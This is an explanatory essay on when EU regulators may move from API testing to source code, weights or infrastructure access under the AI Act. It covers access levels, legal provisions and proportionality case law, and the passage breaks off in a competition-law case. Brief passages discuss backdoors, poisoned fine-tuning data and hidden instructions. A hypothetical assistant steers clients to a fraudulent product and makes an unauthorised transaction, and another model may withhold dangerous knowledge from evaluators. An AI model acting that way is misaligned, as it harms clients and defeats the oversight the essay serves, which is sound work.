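# When Regulators Should Move from API Testing to Source Code, Weights or Infrastructure Access in AI Oversight

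## The kinds of access a regulator can have to an AI model

A regulator can learn about a company's AI models by reading documents, sending test questions to a model and studying the answers, examining the model's inner workings, reading the program code, or inspecting the computers on which the model runs. These methods differ in what they can uncover and in the burden they place on the company, which has trade secrets to protect. If the company's models are very capable, the theft of some of its files would also endanger other people. Regulators therefore need criteria for deciding when testing a model from the outside is enough and when they may ask for more access.

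The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the large language models behind chatbots. It sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A written request is about the least intrusive tool such an office has.

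### Weights, code and infrastructure

A large language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. To produce a reply, a computer turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long series of calculations to score every word or word fragment that could come next. The computer then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. Training starts with more or less random values and adjusts them in small steps until the output comes close to what the developer wanted.

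The source code is the program, written by people and increasingly by AI tools, that defines the model's calculations, runs its training and serves it to users. The hosting infrastructure is what the code and model run on, including the chips and servers, the software that directs users' requests, and the logs. The provider is the company that develops the model and places it on the market.

An evaluator who reads the source code can learn how a model was trained, but not what weights the training produced. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) covers what an auditor might request short of the trained model: the training data, the training procedure, and the "skeleton", its term for the architecture without the weights. Each is compatible with many different models. Two models with the same skeleton can behave very differently, and two models trained on the same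 data can differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness because the developer chose different settings. Only access to the trained model itself avoids this problem. Even then, the weights are unlabelled numbers, so an evaluator has to run the model to find out what it does.

Code and training procedures can still be worth reading. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's News Feed. Around 2017, one of its ranking objectives gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". Facebook's data scientists later found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An outsider who had seen that weight could have asked the company to justify it well before anyone had measured its effect.

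### Black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

The usual terms for kinds of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI and added a category for everything around the model.

With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. For example, the evaluator might ask for working attack code in a thousand different wordings and count how often the model supplies it. The provider may broaden black-box access by switching off the filters that screen questions and answers, offering a version of the model without safety training, or showing the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Anthropic, Google,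 Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals or a limited power to change the model. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how reliably a model answers a multiple-choice question on virology. Without grey-box access, the evaluator has to ask the question many times and count the correct answers. With access to the output probabilities, one run gives the likelihood of each option. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such estimates vary less from test to test. Evaluators may also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on examples they choose, to see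 whether an ability that safety training had suppressed comes back.

White-box access lets an evaluator read and alter the model's internal states, its gradients (which show how the output would change if any given number in the model changed slightly) and the objective used in further training. Casper and colleagues describe a test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. With black-box access, an evaluator can only compare the answers given to users who call themselves conservative or liberal. White-box access also lets the evaluator train a small classifier on the model's internal states to check whether they contain information about the user's politics. If the classifier finds none, that is better evidence that the model will not tailor its answers to the user's politics than any number of sample conversations.

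Outside-the-box access covers a model's source code, training data, documentation and internal test results, as well as the staff who can explain them. An evaluator might learn from these materials that an unrepresentative group produced the training examples, and then test the model for biases that group would be expected to have.

Definitions of these kinds of access vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts training data as part of white-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), written for people who investigate incidents, describes a grey-box investigator as typically a business that uses someone else's model. That business has the logs and the instructions given to the model but sees none of its internals. A regulator and a provider could therefore agree on "grey-box access" and mean quite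 different things by it.

| What the evaluator gets | Where authors put it | Sense used below |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Charnock and colleagues: black-box; Brundage and colleagues: grey-box | Black-box |
| Logits (the raw scores behind the output probabilities) | Brundage and colleagues: grey-box; Charnock and colleagues: grey-box to view, white-box for full access | Grey-box to read, white-box to alter |
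| Fine-tuning on chosen data | Charnock and colleagues: grey-box; Casper and colleagues: white-box | Grey-box |
| Training data | Casper and colleagues: outside-the-box; Brundage and colleagues, Dehghantanha and Homayoun: white-box | Outside-the-box |
| Source code | Casper and colleagues: outside-the-box; Cen and Alur: white-box | Outside-the-box |

### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues argue that the level of model access, from black-box to white-box, is only one of three things an evaluator needs. The other two are information about the model and enough time to evaluate it.

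Under model information, they list four subjects: the training data, how the provider deploys the model, the provider's own tests, and its safety measures. Disclosure on each can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For the provider's own tests, minimal disclosure might be a yes-or-no statement on whether anything in them contradicts the evaluator's findings, while comprehensive disclosure would include full reports and transcripts.

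Time matters because a team with only a week can do little more than run the tests it already has. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week in 2025.

They then bundle the three aspects into Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes the one before.

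| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with chain of thought, versions without safety training, and filters that can be switched off | Adds fine-tuning on chosen data, output probabilities and the responses of safety filters | Adds activations (internal states), gradients, custom training objectives and direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, topics covered in training, statements about internal tests, description of safety measures | Adds test methods and detailed deployment settings | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports |
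| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step-changes in capability, or releases that hinge on the result |

"Systemic risk" is the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The levels describe only access. Brundage and colleagues propose separate AI Assurance Levels to grade how far anyone should trust the result. AL3 was still an experimental category in January 2026, when Charnock and colleagues reported that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box methods on closed models.

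The access levels don't fully match their labels. AL1 supposedly comes with minimal information, yet it includes the architecture of the safety filters, which the same paper elsewhere classes as substantial disclosure. AL2 adds no information about training data. These inconsistencies probably reflect what companies have been willing to hand over so far, and they are a reason to use the levels only as shorthand and list each item in an actual request.

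A provider can, to a point, offer more of one aspect of access to make up for less of another. For example, output probabilities let an evaluator reach the same statistical confidence with fewer runs, which helps if time is short. But Charnock and colleagues doubt that the aspects can replace each other in general. An evaluator limited to queries would struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, even with the whole training set and a full specification.

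### What makes access intrusive

Charnock and colleagues had voluntary evaluations in mind. A regulator that compels access has to justify the burden it imposes. That burden depends on at least six things: how deep into the model the access goes, how broad it is, how long it lasts, who looks, where they look, and whether anything leaves the premises.

In one hypothetical demand, two inspectors spend three days in a room at the provider's offices, run classifiers on the model's internal states, and leave with a page of results. In another, a team of twenty spends a year reading the provider's board minutes, internal emails and incident reports without examining the model. Only the first demand involves white-box access, but most companies would surely prefer it to the second. A demand can be very broad even if it doesn't include the weights. Brundage and colleagues' list of things an auditor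 might see includes approval emails, records of computing use, meetings, interviews with directors and casual conversations with employees.

It also matters who has the access. A company's own staff may have full white-box access while outside researchers can often only query the model, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). The same act can therefore be routine for an employee but a serious exposure when an outsider does it. Evaluators who work for several AI companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the bigger risk, because developers regularly recruit from their competitors.

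A regulator can do white-box testing without holding a copy of the model's weights. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" access for an arrangement in which evaluators can run any procedure they like on the model but cannot copy its parameters. Evaluators may work remotely through a specially built API, or on site in a secure room, and in both cases the weights stay on the provider's premises. In Casper and colleagues' comparison of evaluation techniques, de facto white-box access allows everything that full white-box access does, from gradient-based attacks to fine-tuning, except copying the parameters. A white-box test at the provider can therefore go as deep as one on the regulator's own machines without creating a second copy that could be stolen.

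A regulator that holds its own copy of the weights can run tests that nobody at the provider can watch, and can repeat them after the provider has withdrawn the model. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that prevent the company under audit from observing or influencing the work, and a room on the company's own premises does not guarantee that. Casper and colleagues also concede that an API that is comprehensive, flexible and secure all at once is still an open research problem. These are arguments about independence and convenience, and a regulator that wants a copy of the weights should have to make them openly, because needing to look inside the model does not justify holding a copy.

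It is not always obvious how much a disclosure reveals about a model. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights would pose little risk, but that certain products of weights and internal states could allow an outsider to reconstruct the parameters. Output probabilities sent over an ordinary API can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. A remote grey-box test may therefore leak more of the design than a white-box test in a secure room where testers can take out only their conclusions.

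### Why "deeper" is not a single line

Levels of access to the trained model itself can be ranked. As Cen and Alur observe, anyone with the weights can calculate the output probabilities, and anyone with the probabilities has at least what a black-box user has. Source code, training data and server logs do not fit in this ranking, because none of them can be derived from the weights.

In a hypothetical case from Dehghantanha and Homayoun, a financial advice firm uses an assistant built on another company's language model. Over several weeks the assistant starts to steer clients toward a fraudulent product, and it eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted entry in the document store that the assistant consults, hidden instructions, a model update, or a weak check on the tool that executes transactions. An investigator with the weights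 and the training data can test for poisoning, but must search the firm's document store and logs for a corrupted entry, because that entry was never in the weights. In practice, they add, investigators often have only part of the evidence, such as weights without training data or logs without the instructions the model was working under.

Regulators tend to think of access in steps. An escalation ladder is an ordered set of access steps from least to most intrusive, such as written questions, API tests, grey-box tests, on-site white-box tests and custody. An agency can adopt a ladder as a working habit and skip a step when it has reason to. An exhaustion condition is a legal rule that lets the agency demand deeper access only after it has used up the lighter methods or shown them to be insufficient. A provider could go to court over a breach. The AI Act has wording that points toward such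 a condition. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives insufficient information from earlier requests as one ground for evaluating a model. However, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists APIs, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure side by side.

Requiring lighter methods to be "used up" can lead to very different results from requiring them to be "shown to be insufficient". In the case of the financial assistant, a regulator that had to use up the lighter methods would spend weeks querying the model before it could ask for the logs, and the corrupted entry might be gone by then. If it only had to show that those methods were insufficient, it could explain on the first day why the model's answers could not establish what was in the document store. Under either rule, someone must also decide which methods count as lighter, and a provider and a regulator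 may well disagree about that because there are six dimensions to consider.

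## What the EU AI Act requires before deeper access

Under the EU's AI Act, an authority can obtain the source code of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, only after lighter checks have failed. For a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, the Act sets a condition for opening some evaluations, but once an evaluation is open, the authority doesn't have to try one kind of access before another. The provider of a high-risk system can therefore object in court that the authority skipped a step, while the developer of a general-purpose model usually has to make the harder argument that the demand was unnecessary or excessive.

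### Source code of high-risk systems

An AI system counts as high-risk if it is intended for use in one of several sensitive areas, such as hiring, credit scoring or border control, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, enforce the rules for these systems. The European Commission's *Article 74* page sets out their access rights in paragraphs 12 and 13.

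Article 74(12) lets market surveillance authorities see a provider's documentation and the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk AI system, as far as is relevant and necessary for their work. The provider may have to give this access through an API, which here means a way to read files and data remotely, not to query the model.

Paragraph 13, which covers source code, is much stricter. The authority must give reasons for its request and must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Tests, audits and checks of the provider's data and documents must also have been exhausted or have "proved insufficient".

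Suppose an authority suspects that a hiring system marks down applicants who took a career break. It submits several thousand pairs of CVs that differ only in the break and finds a consistent gap in the scores. The tests can't show whether a programmer wrote a rule that subtracts points or the model picked up the pattern in training. Because the Act requires that testing has been "exhausted or proved insufficient", the authority can now ask for the source code without running every other possible test. It probably couldn't have asked before running any, since the past tense suggests that someone has to try testing first. An authority might reply that the documents alone sometimes show that no test would help, but no court has had to decide this yet.

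The condition also refers to checks "based on the data and documentation provided by the provider". If those words also apply to the tests, the authority only has to work with what the provider has handed over, and can request source code sooner if that is very little. If they apply only to the document checks, the authority may have to test the running system first. The first reading seems fairer to the authority, which can't control how much it receives.

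Neither paragraph mentions weights. In the hiring example, if the model learned the pattern in training, it is in the weights rather than the code. The authority would then have to argue that the weights are part of the documentation, or fall back on its general powers. The EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, which covers products of all kinds, lets authorities carry out unannounced inspections, buy samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. Paragraph 12 expressly preserves these powers, while paragraph 13 doesn't mention them. An authority that reverse-engineers a sample might learn much of what the source code contains without meeting the conditions for requesting it. The provider could object that the AI Act is the more specific law and should prevail. Reverse-engineering is also of little use if the system runs only on the provider's servers.

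Legal commentary has not settled much of this. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Article 74. Market surveillance and control of AI systems*, note that the Act gives no examples of when access to data or code is necessary and does not explain when remote access is "appropriate". They suggest that authorities may have to match their powers to the risk, as they do under the Market Surveillance Regulation. They also argue that a possible interference with fundamental rights should count as a reason to use the source code power. That would help the authority in the hiring case show why the matter is serious, but it would still have to try lighter checks, because both conditions have to hold and a serious suspicion does not make a document check insufficient.

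According to Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, critics of the draft Act warned that data sets might no longer exist when an authority asked for them, and that data protection law generally pushes companies to keep less data. If a provider has deleted its training data, the authority cannot carry out checks based on that data and can reasonably call them insufficient. A company that deletes data for good reasons may therefore face an earlier request for its code.

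Many different bodies will have to interpret these words. The authority is usually the financial supervisor for banks, and it may be the data protection authority for some police and border systems. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou expect the European AI Board, which has one official from each member state, to work out the details.

Authorities have made almost no use of these powers so far. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Until the requirements apply, an authority can hardly show that it needs source code to check whether a system meets them. The amendment left paragraphs 12 and 13 unchanged,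 although the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) had asked the EU to remove the source code provisions.

### The trained model and notified bodies

Some high-risk systems need a certificate from a notified body before they go on sale. A notified body is an independent organisation, often a private company, that a member state has authorised to assess products. In the Act as adopted in 2024, point 4.5 of Annex VII allows such a body access to the "training and trained models", including their relevant parameters, which covers the weights. The body must make a reasoned request, the access must be necessary, and all other reasonable means must have been exhausted and proved insufficient.

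On paper, this is stricter than the rule for source code. A market surveillance authority can stop testing and ask for the code as soon as it sees that its tests won't be enough. A notified body in the same position must first try the remaining methods. The word "reasonable" softens this requirement a little, because a test that plainly can't help is not a reasonable means. But a provider that wants to delay access has more room to object under the annex than under Article 74.

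The Act gives public authorities access to the source code but gives notified bodies, the private certifiers, access to the model. This odd mismatch looks more like a product of negotiation than a considered view of what each needs. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 gave both access to source code, where necessary and on a reasoned request. The Council, which represents the member states, kept source code in its text of December 2022 but added the condition that other means be "exhausted or proved insufficient". Parliament's amendments of June 2023 replaced source code with the training and trained models, and required other means to be both exhausted and insufficient. The final Act uses the Council's version for authorities and Parliament's for notified bodies.

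### Trade agreements and the source code rule

The limits on source code also have a history in trade policy. Many recent trade agreements forbid governments from demanding the source code of foreign software. The original worry was that some countries made companies hand over their technology in return for market access. In January 2021 Kristina Irion, a law professor in Amsterdam, presented a study to members of the European Parliament and the Commission. She feared that the EU was negotiating away its freedom to regulate (University of Amsterdam, *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation*, 2021).

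About ten weeks later, the Commission's trade department intervened in the drafting of the AI Act. Euractiv's *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes* describes this, using internal documents that Irion obtained through a freedom-of-information request. *Digital Trade Rulez*, in the trade newsletter Most Favoured Nation, reproduces much of the report. In a note of 9 April 2021, the trade department asked its colleagues in digital policy to delete the word "full" from the provisions giving notified bodies and market surveillance authorities access to source code. It also asked them to let notified bodies have the code only to assess a high-risk system's conformity, and to impose confidentiality duties on everyone who received it. The Commission's proposal, published later that month, included all the changes.

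The trade department wanted to bring the Act into line with the EU's trade agreement with the United Kingdom. Article 207 of that agreement, which Most Favoured Nation quotes in full, forbids either side from requiring access to source code owned by a person or company from the other side. It exempts courts, competition authorities, and regulators acting under laws on "public safety with regard to users online", provided the regulators guard against unauthorised disclosure. An authority investigating discrimination in a British company's hiring software would struggle to show that its case concerned the safety of users online. It would probably have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, and the government invoking an exception must prove that it applies.

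The papers are good evidence that trade commitments narrowed the proposal, but they explain only part of today's rule. None of the changes that Euractiv reported required an authority to exhaust lighter methods first. The Council and Parliament added that condition later. Trade was still a background concern. The Commission at first withheld some trade department papers on the AI Act from a non-governmental organisation because of talks at the World Trade Organization and with individual countries, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access*. It released more in September 2024, after the Act had passed. But no published document shows a trade official asking that authorities be required to exhaust lighter methods first.

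*Algorithms Off-limits* (Irion, 2022) compares several source code clauses in trade agreements, which differ a good deal. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada also protects algorithms expressed in source code, but allows a regulator or court to demand them for a specific investigation or proceeding. The clause in the CPTPP, a Pacific agreement, covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The RCEP, a large Asia-Pacific agreement of 2020, has no source code clause.

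Irion's main objection is that the exemptions suit individual investigations after a product is on the market, but not laws that require every product of a certain kind to pass an audit first. The exemptions also often leave out private auditors. On this view, Article 74(13) is fairly safe, since an authority makes a reasoned request in a particular case. The provision for notified bodies was more exposed, because it concerns certification before sale, often by private companies. Parliament's switch from source code to trained models may have reduced that exposure, intentionally or not. Irion uses a dictionary definition of source code, "a program in a source language", which does not cover weights. If that is right, the clauses protect the code but not the weights, which would usually be more damaging to lose.

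Irion also argues that the clauses can block compulsory API access, because programmers write APIs in source code. This argument is less convincing, since a regulator that sends questions through an API never sees the code behind it. It is stronger against a law that makes companies build a standard interface for auditors, because that affects how they write their code.

Newer agreements make exceptions for official checks, but they have not ended the dispute. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) discusses problems with the exceptions that matter to the United Kingdom, including who counts as a "conformity assessment body" and what happens when non-state organisations audit AI before its release. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, accepts that the EU's digital trade agreements with Singapore and Korea contain important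 exceptions but considers them too limited. Clauses of this kind should pose little problem for a regulator investigating one company, but outside auditors and routine checks before release are harder cases.

### Two grounds for evaluating a general-purpose model

For general-purpose models, Article 91 lets the Commission demand in writing the documentation that a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office or outside experts evaluate the model itself. It allows these evaluations on two grounds, and the AI Office has to consult the AI Board first in either case.

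The compliance ground, in Article 92(1)(a), lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its provider has met its obligations, if the information gathered under Article 91 is "insufficient". Suppose a provider reports that its model gives no useful help with dangerous viruses, and supplies only summary scores. The AI Office asks for the full transcripts and finds that the model mostly refused to answer. It still can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or just withholds it, so it can open an evaluation. The Act doesn't require it to send another round of questions first. The information is presumably also insufficient if a provider ignores a request or answers half of it, since otherwise a company could prevent an evaluation by staying silent.

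The AI Office must meet this condition to open an evaluation, but the condition doesn't determine how deep the evaluation goes. After the documents, the Act sets no order for the kinds of access the Office can seek. In the virus example, once the transcripts have proved insufficient, the Act doesn't require the Office to query the model through an API before asking to fine-tune it or work with its weights.

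The systemic-risk ground, in Article 92(1)(b), has no such condition. It lets the AI Office investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model that the Act classes as having systemic risk. The Office would typically do this after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it, but the Act says "in particular" after such an alert, so the Office can also act without one. In the virus example, it could start an evaluation without first sending a written request if the model is in that class.

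The two grounds can cover the same facts. Providers of models with systemic risk have a duty to assess and reduce those risks, so a doubt about the risk is often also a doubt about compliance. A provider might suspect the AI Office of choosing the systemic-risk ground to avoid the insufficiency condition. Article 92(4) offers some protection, since a request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. The systemic-risk power is meant for plausible dangers, so using it will look like a pretext if the stated reasons concern only missing paperwork.

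Article 92(3), as published by the European Commission, allows access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, distinguished API access from the "further" means and wanted APIs to be the preferred method. The wording gives this some support, because APIs come first and "further" can suggest a next step. But "further" can also just mean "other", and "or" offers a choice. The best argument against reading an exhaustion condition into Article 92(3) is that the drafters included one in Article 74(13) of the same Act but not here.

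The EU had the same commitments under its trade agreements when it adopted Article 92(3), yet it gave the Commission access to the source code of general-purpose models without requiring it to try lighter methods first. Its legislators evidently didn't think trade law required such a condition.

Article 92(7) provides for a "structured dialogue", in which the AI Office asks the provider about its internal tests and safeguards before requesting access. The AI Office "may" start one, so a provider can't insist on it. A dialogue will often be sensible anyway, because the AI Office could learn that the provider has already run the test in question, or that the model version the Office wants doesn't exist.

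The strongest limit in the text is Article 78(2), which allows authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and exercising their powers. This partly serves as an exhaustion condition, because a copy of the weights is not strictly necessary if an API test would settle the question just as well. However, the AI Office can explain in advance why an API test would fail, without having to run it. It is less clear how Article 78(2) applies when inspectors examine a model on the provider's premises and leave with a page of results, since they have had deep access but taken very little data. The AI Office would still be wise to justify such access as strictly necessary, because EU courts can review whether any demand is proportionate.

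### What a decision to request access must contain

The Commission set out the details in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Article 2 covers access. Industry and civil society commented on a draft of 12 March 2026, and comparing that draft with the final text shows which objections the Commission accepted.

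Under Article 2(1), a decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including the time limit. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes the draft, which listed only means, components and conditions. The Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which can matter as much as the kind of access. If an evaluator needs 200,000 answers and the provider allows only a thousand a day, the test would take more than six months.

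This duty to specify helps providers because they can contest each item the AI Office has to name, such as fine-tuning a certain model version for a certain number of weeks. The Office can't demand "full access" and decide later what it wants. In the regulation's preamble, the European Commission gives legal certainty and proportionality as the reasons for the rule.

Article 2(2) first requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". BSA (2026), a software industry group, had complained that the draft contained no necessity test linking access to its purpose, and asked for access to be limited to what was necessary and proportionate. The final text only partly meets that request, because access is appropriate if it helps to achieve the aim, even when less intrusive access would have worked as well. A copy of the weights would therefore be appropriate for almost any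 test of a model's capabilities. Providers who want a stricter standard have to rely on Article 78(2) and general EU law.

The access may include APIs, "internal access", source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The list doesn't rank these forms of access. The regulation doesn't define "internal access", so a decision that used the term without explaining it would be easy to challenge.

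"System state" is also undefined. It could mean the model's internal activations, the memory and instructions around the model during a conversation, or both. BSA asked the Commission to delete "modify" because the word might let officials change how a live model behaves. The Commission kept the word but changed the phrase after it from the unclear "system state interaction with the model" to the system state "during interaction". The final wording fits an evaluator who changes an internal value in a test session to see how the answer changes. It does not suggest a power to alter the product that customers use.

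The clause on employees changed in the opposite direction. In the draft, the last item in the list was "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". According to PPC Land, the business association AI & Partners objected that this made the standard depend on the provider. The objection has some merit, because every engineer at a small company may be able to copy the weights, while a large company may restrict this to a handful of people. The company with weaker internal security would then face the broader demand. The final text doesn't remove this problem. It says that access "may include but is not limited to" all levels of employee access, so employee access is no longer even arguably the upper limit. In principle, the Commission could ask for a tool or a combination of permissions that no single employee has.

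The wording is still "may include", so opening an evaluation does not by itself require a provider to give an inspector everything its staff can see. The Commission has to request that access in its decision, and the request has to suit the evaluation's objectives.

The list leaves out model versions without safety training. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) asked the Commission to state clearly that its powers cover these versions as well as the model with its safeguards in place. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, argued that testing only the released version could hide what the model can do. The final text doesn't mention versions without safety training. Employee-level access should cover such a version if the provider already has one. If not, the Commission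 would have to argue that the provider must create one, which Article 2 doesn't explicitly require.

Article 2(2) requires providers to make sure that technical or other constraints don't "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". This could apply to a filter that blocks questions the evaluators need to ask, or to terms of use that forbid them to probe the model. Article 2(3) covers the logging of the Commission's activity.

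Article 2(4) covers the timing and scope of access. The draft required access in a "timely and effective manner", as Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* puts it. The final version requires it "without undue delay" and within the time limit in the decision, which is easier to enforce. Providers must also give the Commission access to all elements of the model that are "necessary" to meet the evaluation's objectives. This requirement is mainly meant to prevent partial compliance, but a provider can also use it to argue that it owes nothing beyond the necessary elements.

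An implementing regulation can only carry out the law it is based on, so a provider might argue that the list goes beyond the Act. Uuk thinks the list clarifies Article 92(3), while BSA thinks it goes considerably further than the Act. Uuk has the better case on weights, because Article 92(3) gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a model consists mostly of its weights. The Act also introduces source code with the word "including", so access need not be limited to source code.

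Access to infrastructure is less certain. Many providers rent computers from cloud companies, and anyone can host a model whose weights are public. BSA asked the Commission to limit this access to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, but the final text does not include that limit. However, Article 92 requires the provider or its representative, not the cloud company, to give access. If the AI Office needs server logs that only a cloud company holds, a decision addressed to the provider may not be enough to get them.

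| Provision | Trigger | Access | Exhaustion condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 74(12) | A market surveillance authority needs the material for its tasks | Documentation and training, validation and testing data of a high-risk system | None |
| Article 74(13) | Reasoned request; code necessary to assess conformity | Source code of a high-risk system | Yes: tests and checks exhausted or insufficient |
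| Annex VII, point 4.5 | Reasoned request by a notified body; access necessary to assess conformity | Training and trained models, including relevant parameters | Yes: other reasonable means exhausted and insufficient |
| Article 91 | The Commission needs information to assess compliance | Documents and information about a general-purpose model | None |
| Article 92(1)(a) | Assessment of a provider's compliance, after consulting the AI Board | APIs or further technical means, including source code | Partial: information under Article 91 must be insufficient, but no order applies after that |
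| Article 92(1)(b) | Investigation of systemic risk, after consulting the AI Board | Same as for Article 92(1)(a) | None |
| Article 78(2) | Any request for data under the Act | Only strictly necessary data | None |
| Regulation 2026/1755, Article 2 | Decision requesting access under Article 92(3) | May include APIs, internal access, source code, weights, infrastructure, system state and employee-level access | None; access must be appropriate to the objectives |

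## How EU courts test whether a demand is proportionate

A provider that considers an access decision excessive can ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul it. As of early December 2026, no EU court had ruled on access to model weights under the Act. The nearest cases come from competition law, under which the Commission has searched companies and demanded their documents for decades. The rulings in those cases are settled law, but we can only infer how they apply to a language model.

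### Suitable, least onerous and not excessive

Lawyers usually take the test from *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), a judgment of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The Council had banned five hormones in livestock farming. An industry federation and several drug companies argued that the ban would not work because it would create a black market, that it was unnecessary because information and advice would calm consumers, and that traders would lose too much money.

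These objections match the parts of the test. A measure must be appropriate to its aim. If several measures are appropriate, the authority must choose the least onerous. Even then, its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim.

The companies lost on every point. Labels and consumer information were obviously lighter than a ban, but the Court accepted the Council's view that they could not remove the trade barriers created by differing national rules. The Council did not have to choose a lighter measure that would achieve less. More generally, Feshti and Golemi write that the question of necessity arises between instruments that are "equally suitable" for the objective. Engineering results can therefore serve as legal arguments in AI cases. If API tests miss a certain kind of ability, the Commission doesn't have to prefer them when it looks for that ability.

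Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies whenever a measure limits a right in the Charter, such as the right to property. The limit must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. It must also be necessary and proportionate, and it must genuinely serve a general interest or protect other people's rights.

In the hormone case, the Council had political discretion over farm policy, so the Court would have struck down the ban only if it had been "manifestly inappropriate". An access decision, by contrast, is an administrative act against a single company. Max-EuP 2012's encyclopaedia entry, *Principle of Proportionality*, explains that the principle covers such acts as well as legislation, and a provider can reasonably ask for closer scrutiny of them. EU courts give the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions. But in *Commission v Tetra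 Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. A bare statement that API tests are unreliable would probably fail that check.

### The test applied to a demand for weights

Suppose the Commission demands a copy of the weights of the model discussed above, which mostly refused to answer questions about dangerous viruses. Its own experts would then train the refusals away to see what knowledge is left.

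The demand is suitable because the experts can learn what they want to know from the weights. It would be unsuitable if the Commission wanted to know whether the provider had reported an incident on time, because the weights contain no record of that.

Necessity is harder to show. If API tests found a suppressed ability four times out of ten and fine-tuning found it nine times out of ten, the provider couldn't insist on API tests merely because they are less onerous. But if the Commission's experts could fine-tune the model at the provider's offices and still find the ability nine times out of ten, a demand for a copy of the model would fail, because a less onerous option would work just as well. If the Commission wanted a copy so that it could work independently or repeat tests, it would have to explain why that matters in this evaluation.

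Time affects the comparison too. An API test that takes a month longer but gives the same answer may well be equally effective, unless the provider plans to release the model next week.

The result also depends heavily on how each side describes the aim. Article 92(1) of the AI Act limits the Commission to assessing compliance and investigating systemic risks, so it can't define its aim as studying the weights on its own computers, which would require a copy. The provider may argue that the only question is how the released product behaves, which an API test would nearly always be enough to answer. A court would have to compare the options against the aim stated in the decision, so a vague aim makes it easier for the provider to argue for this narrow reading.

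The last part of the test weighs the benefit against the harm. A serious danger to the public can justify a heavy burden on one company, as the hormone case shows. But when a regulator demands a copy of a model's weights, the danger is also a reason against the demand. If the model can help someone make a virus, a second copy gives thieves a second target, and a theft would harm the public as well as the provider. A strong suspicion that a model is dangerous is therefore a better argument for deep testing than for making another copy.

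### Whether a lighter step has to come first

On 27 June 1979, two Commission officials and a British colleague arrived unannounced at National Panasonic's sales offices in Slough to investigate a suspected illegal ban on exports to other member states. They handed over a decision ordering an inspection, started without waiting for the company's solicitor and left the same day with copies of several documents. National Panasonic asked the Court of Justice to annul the decision, arguing that the Commission should first have tried to inspect by consent.

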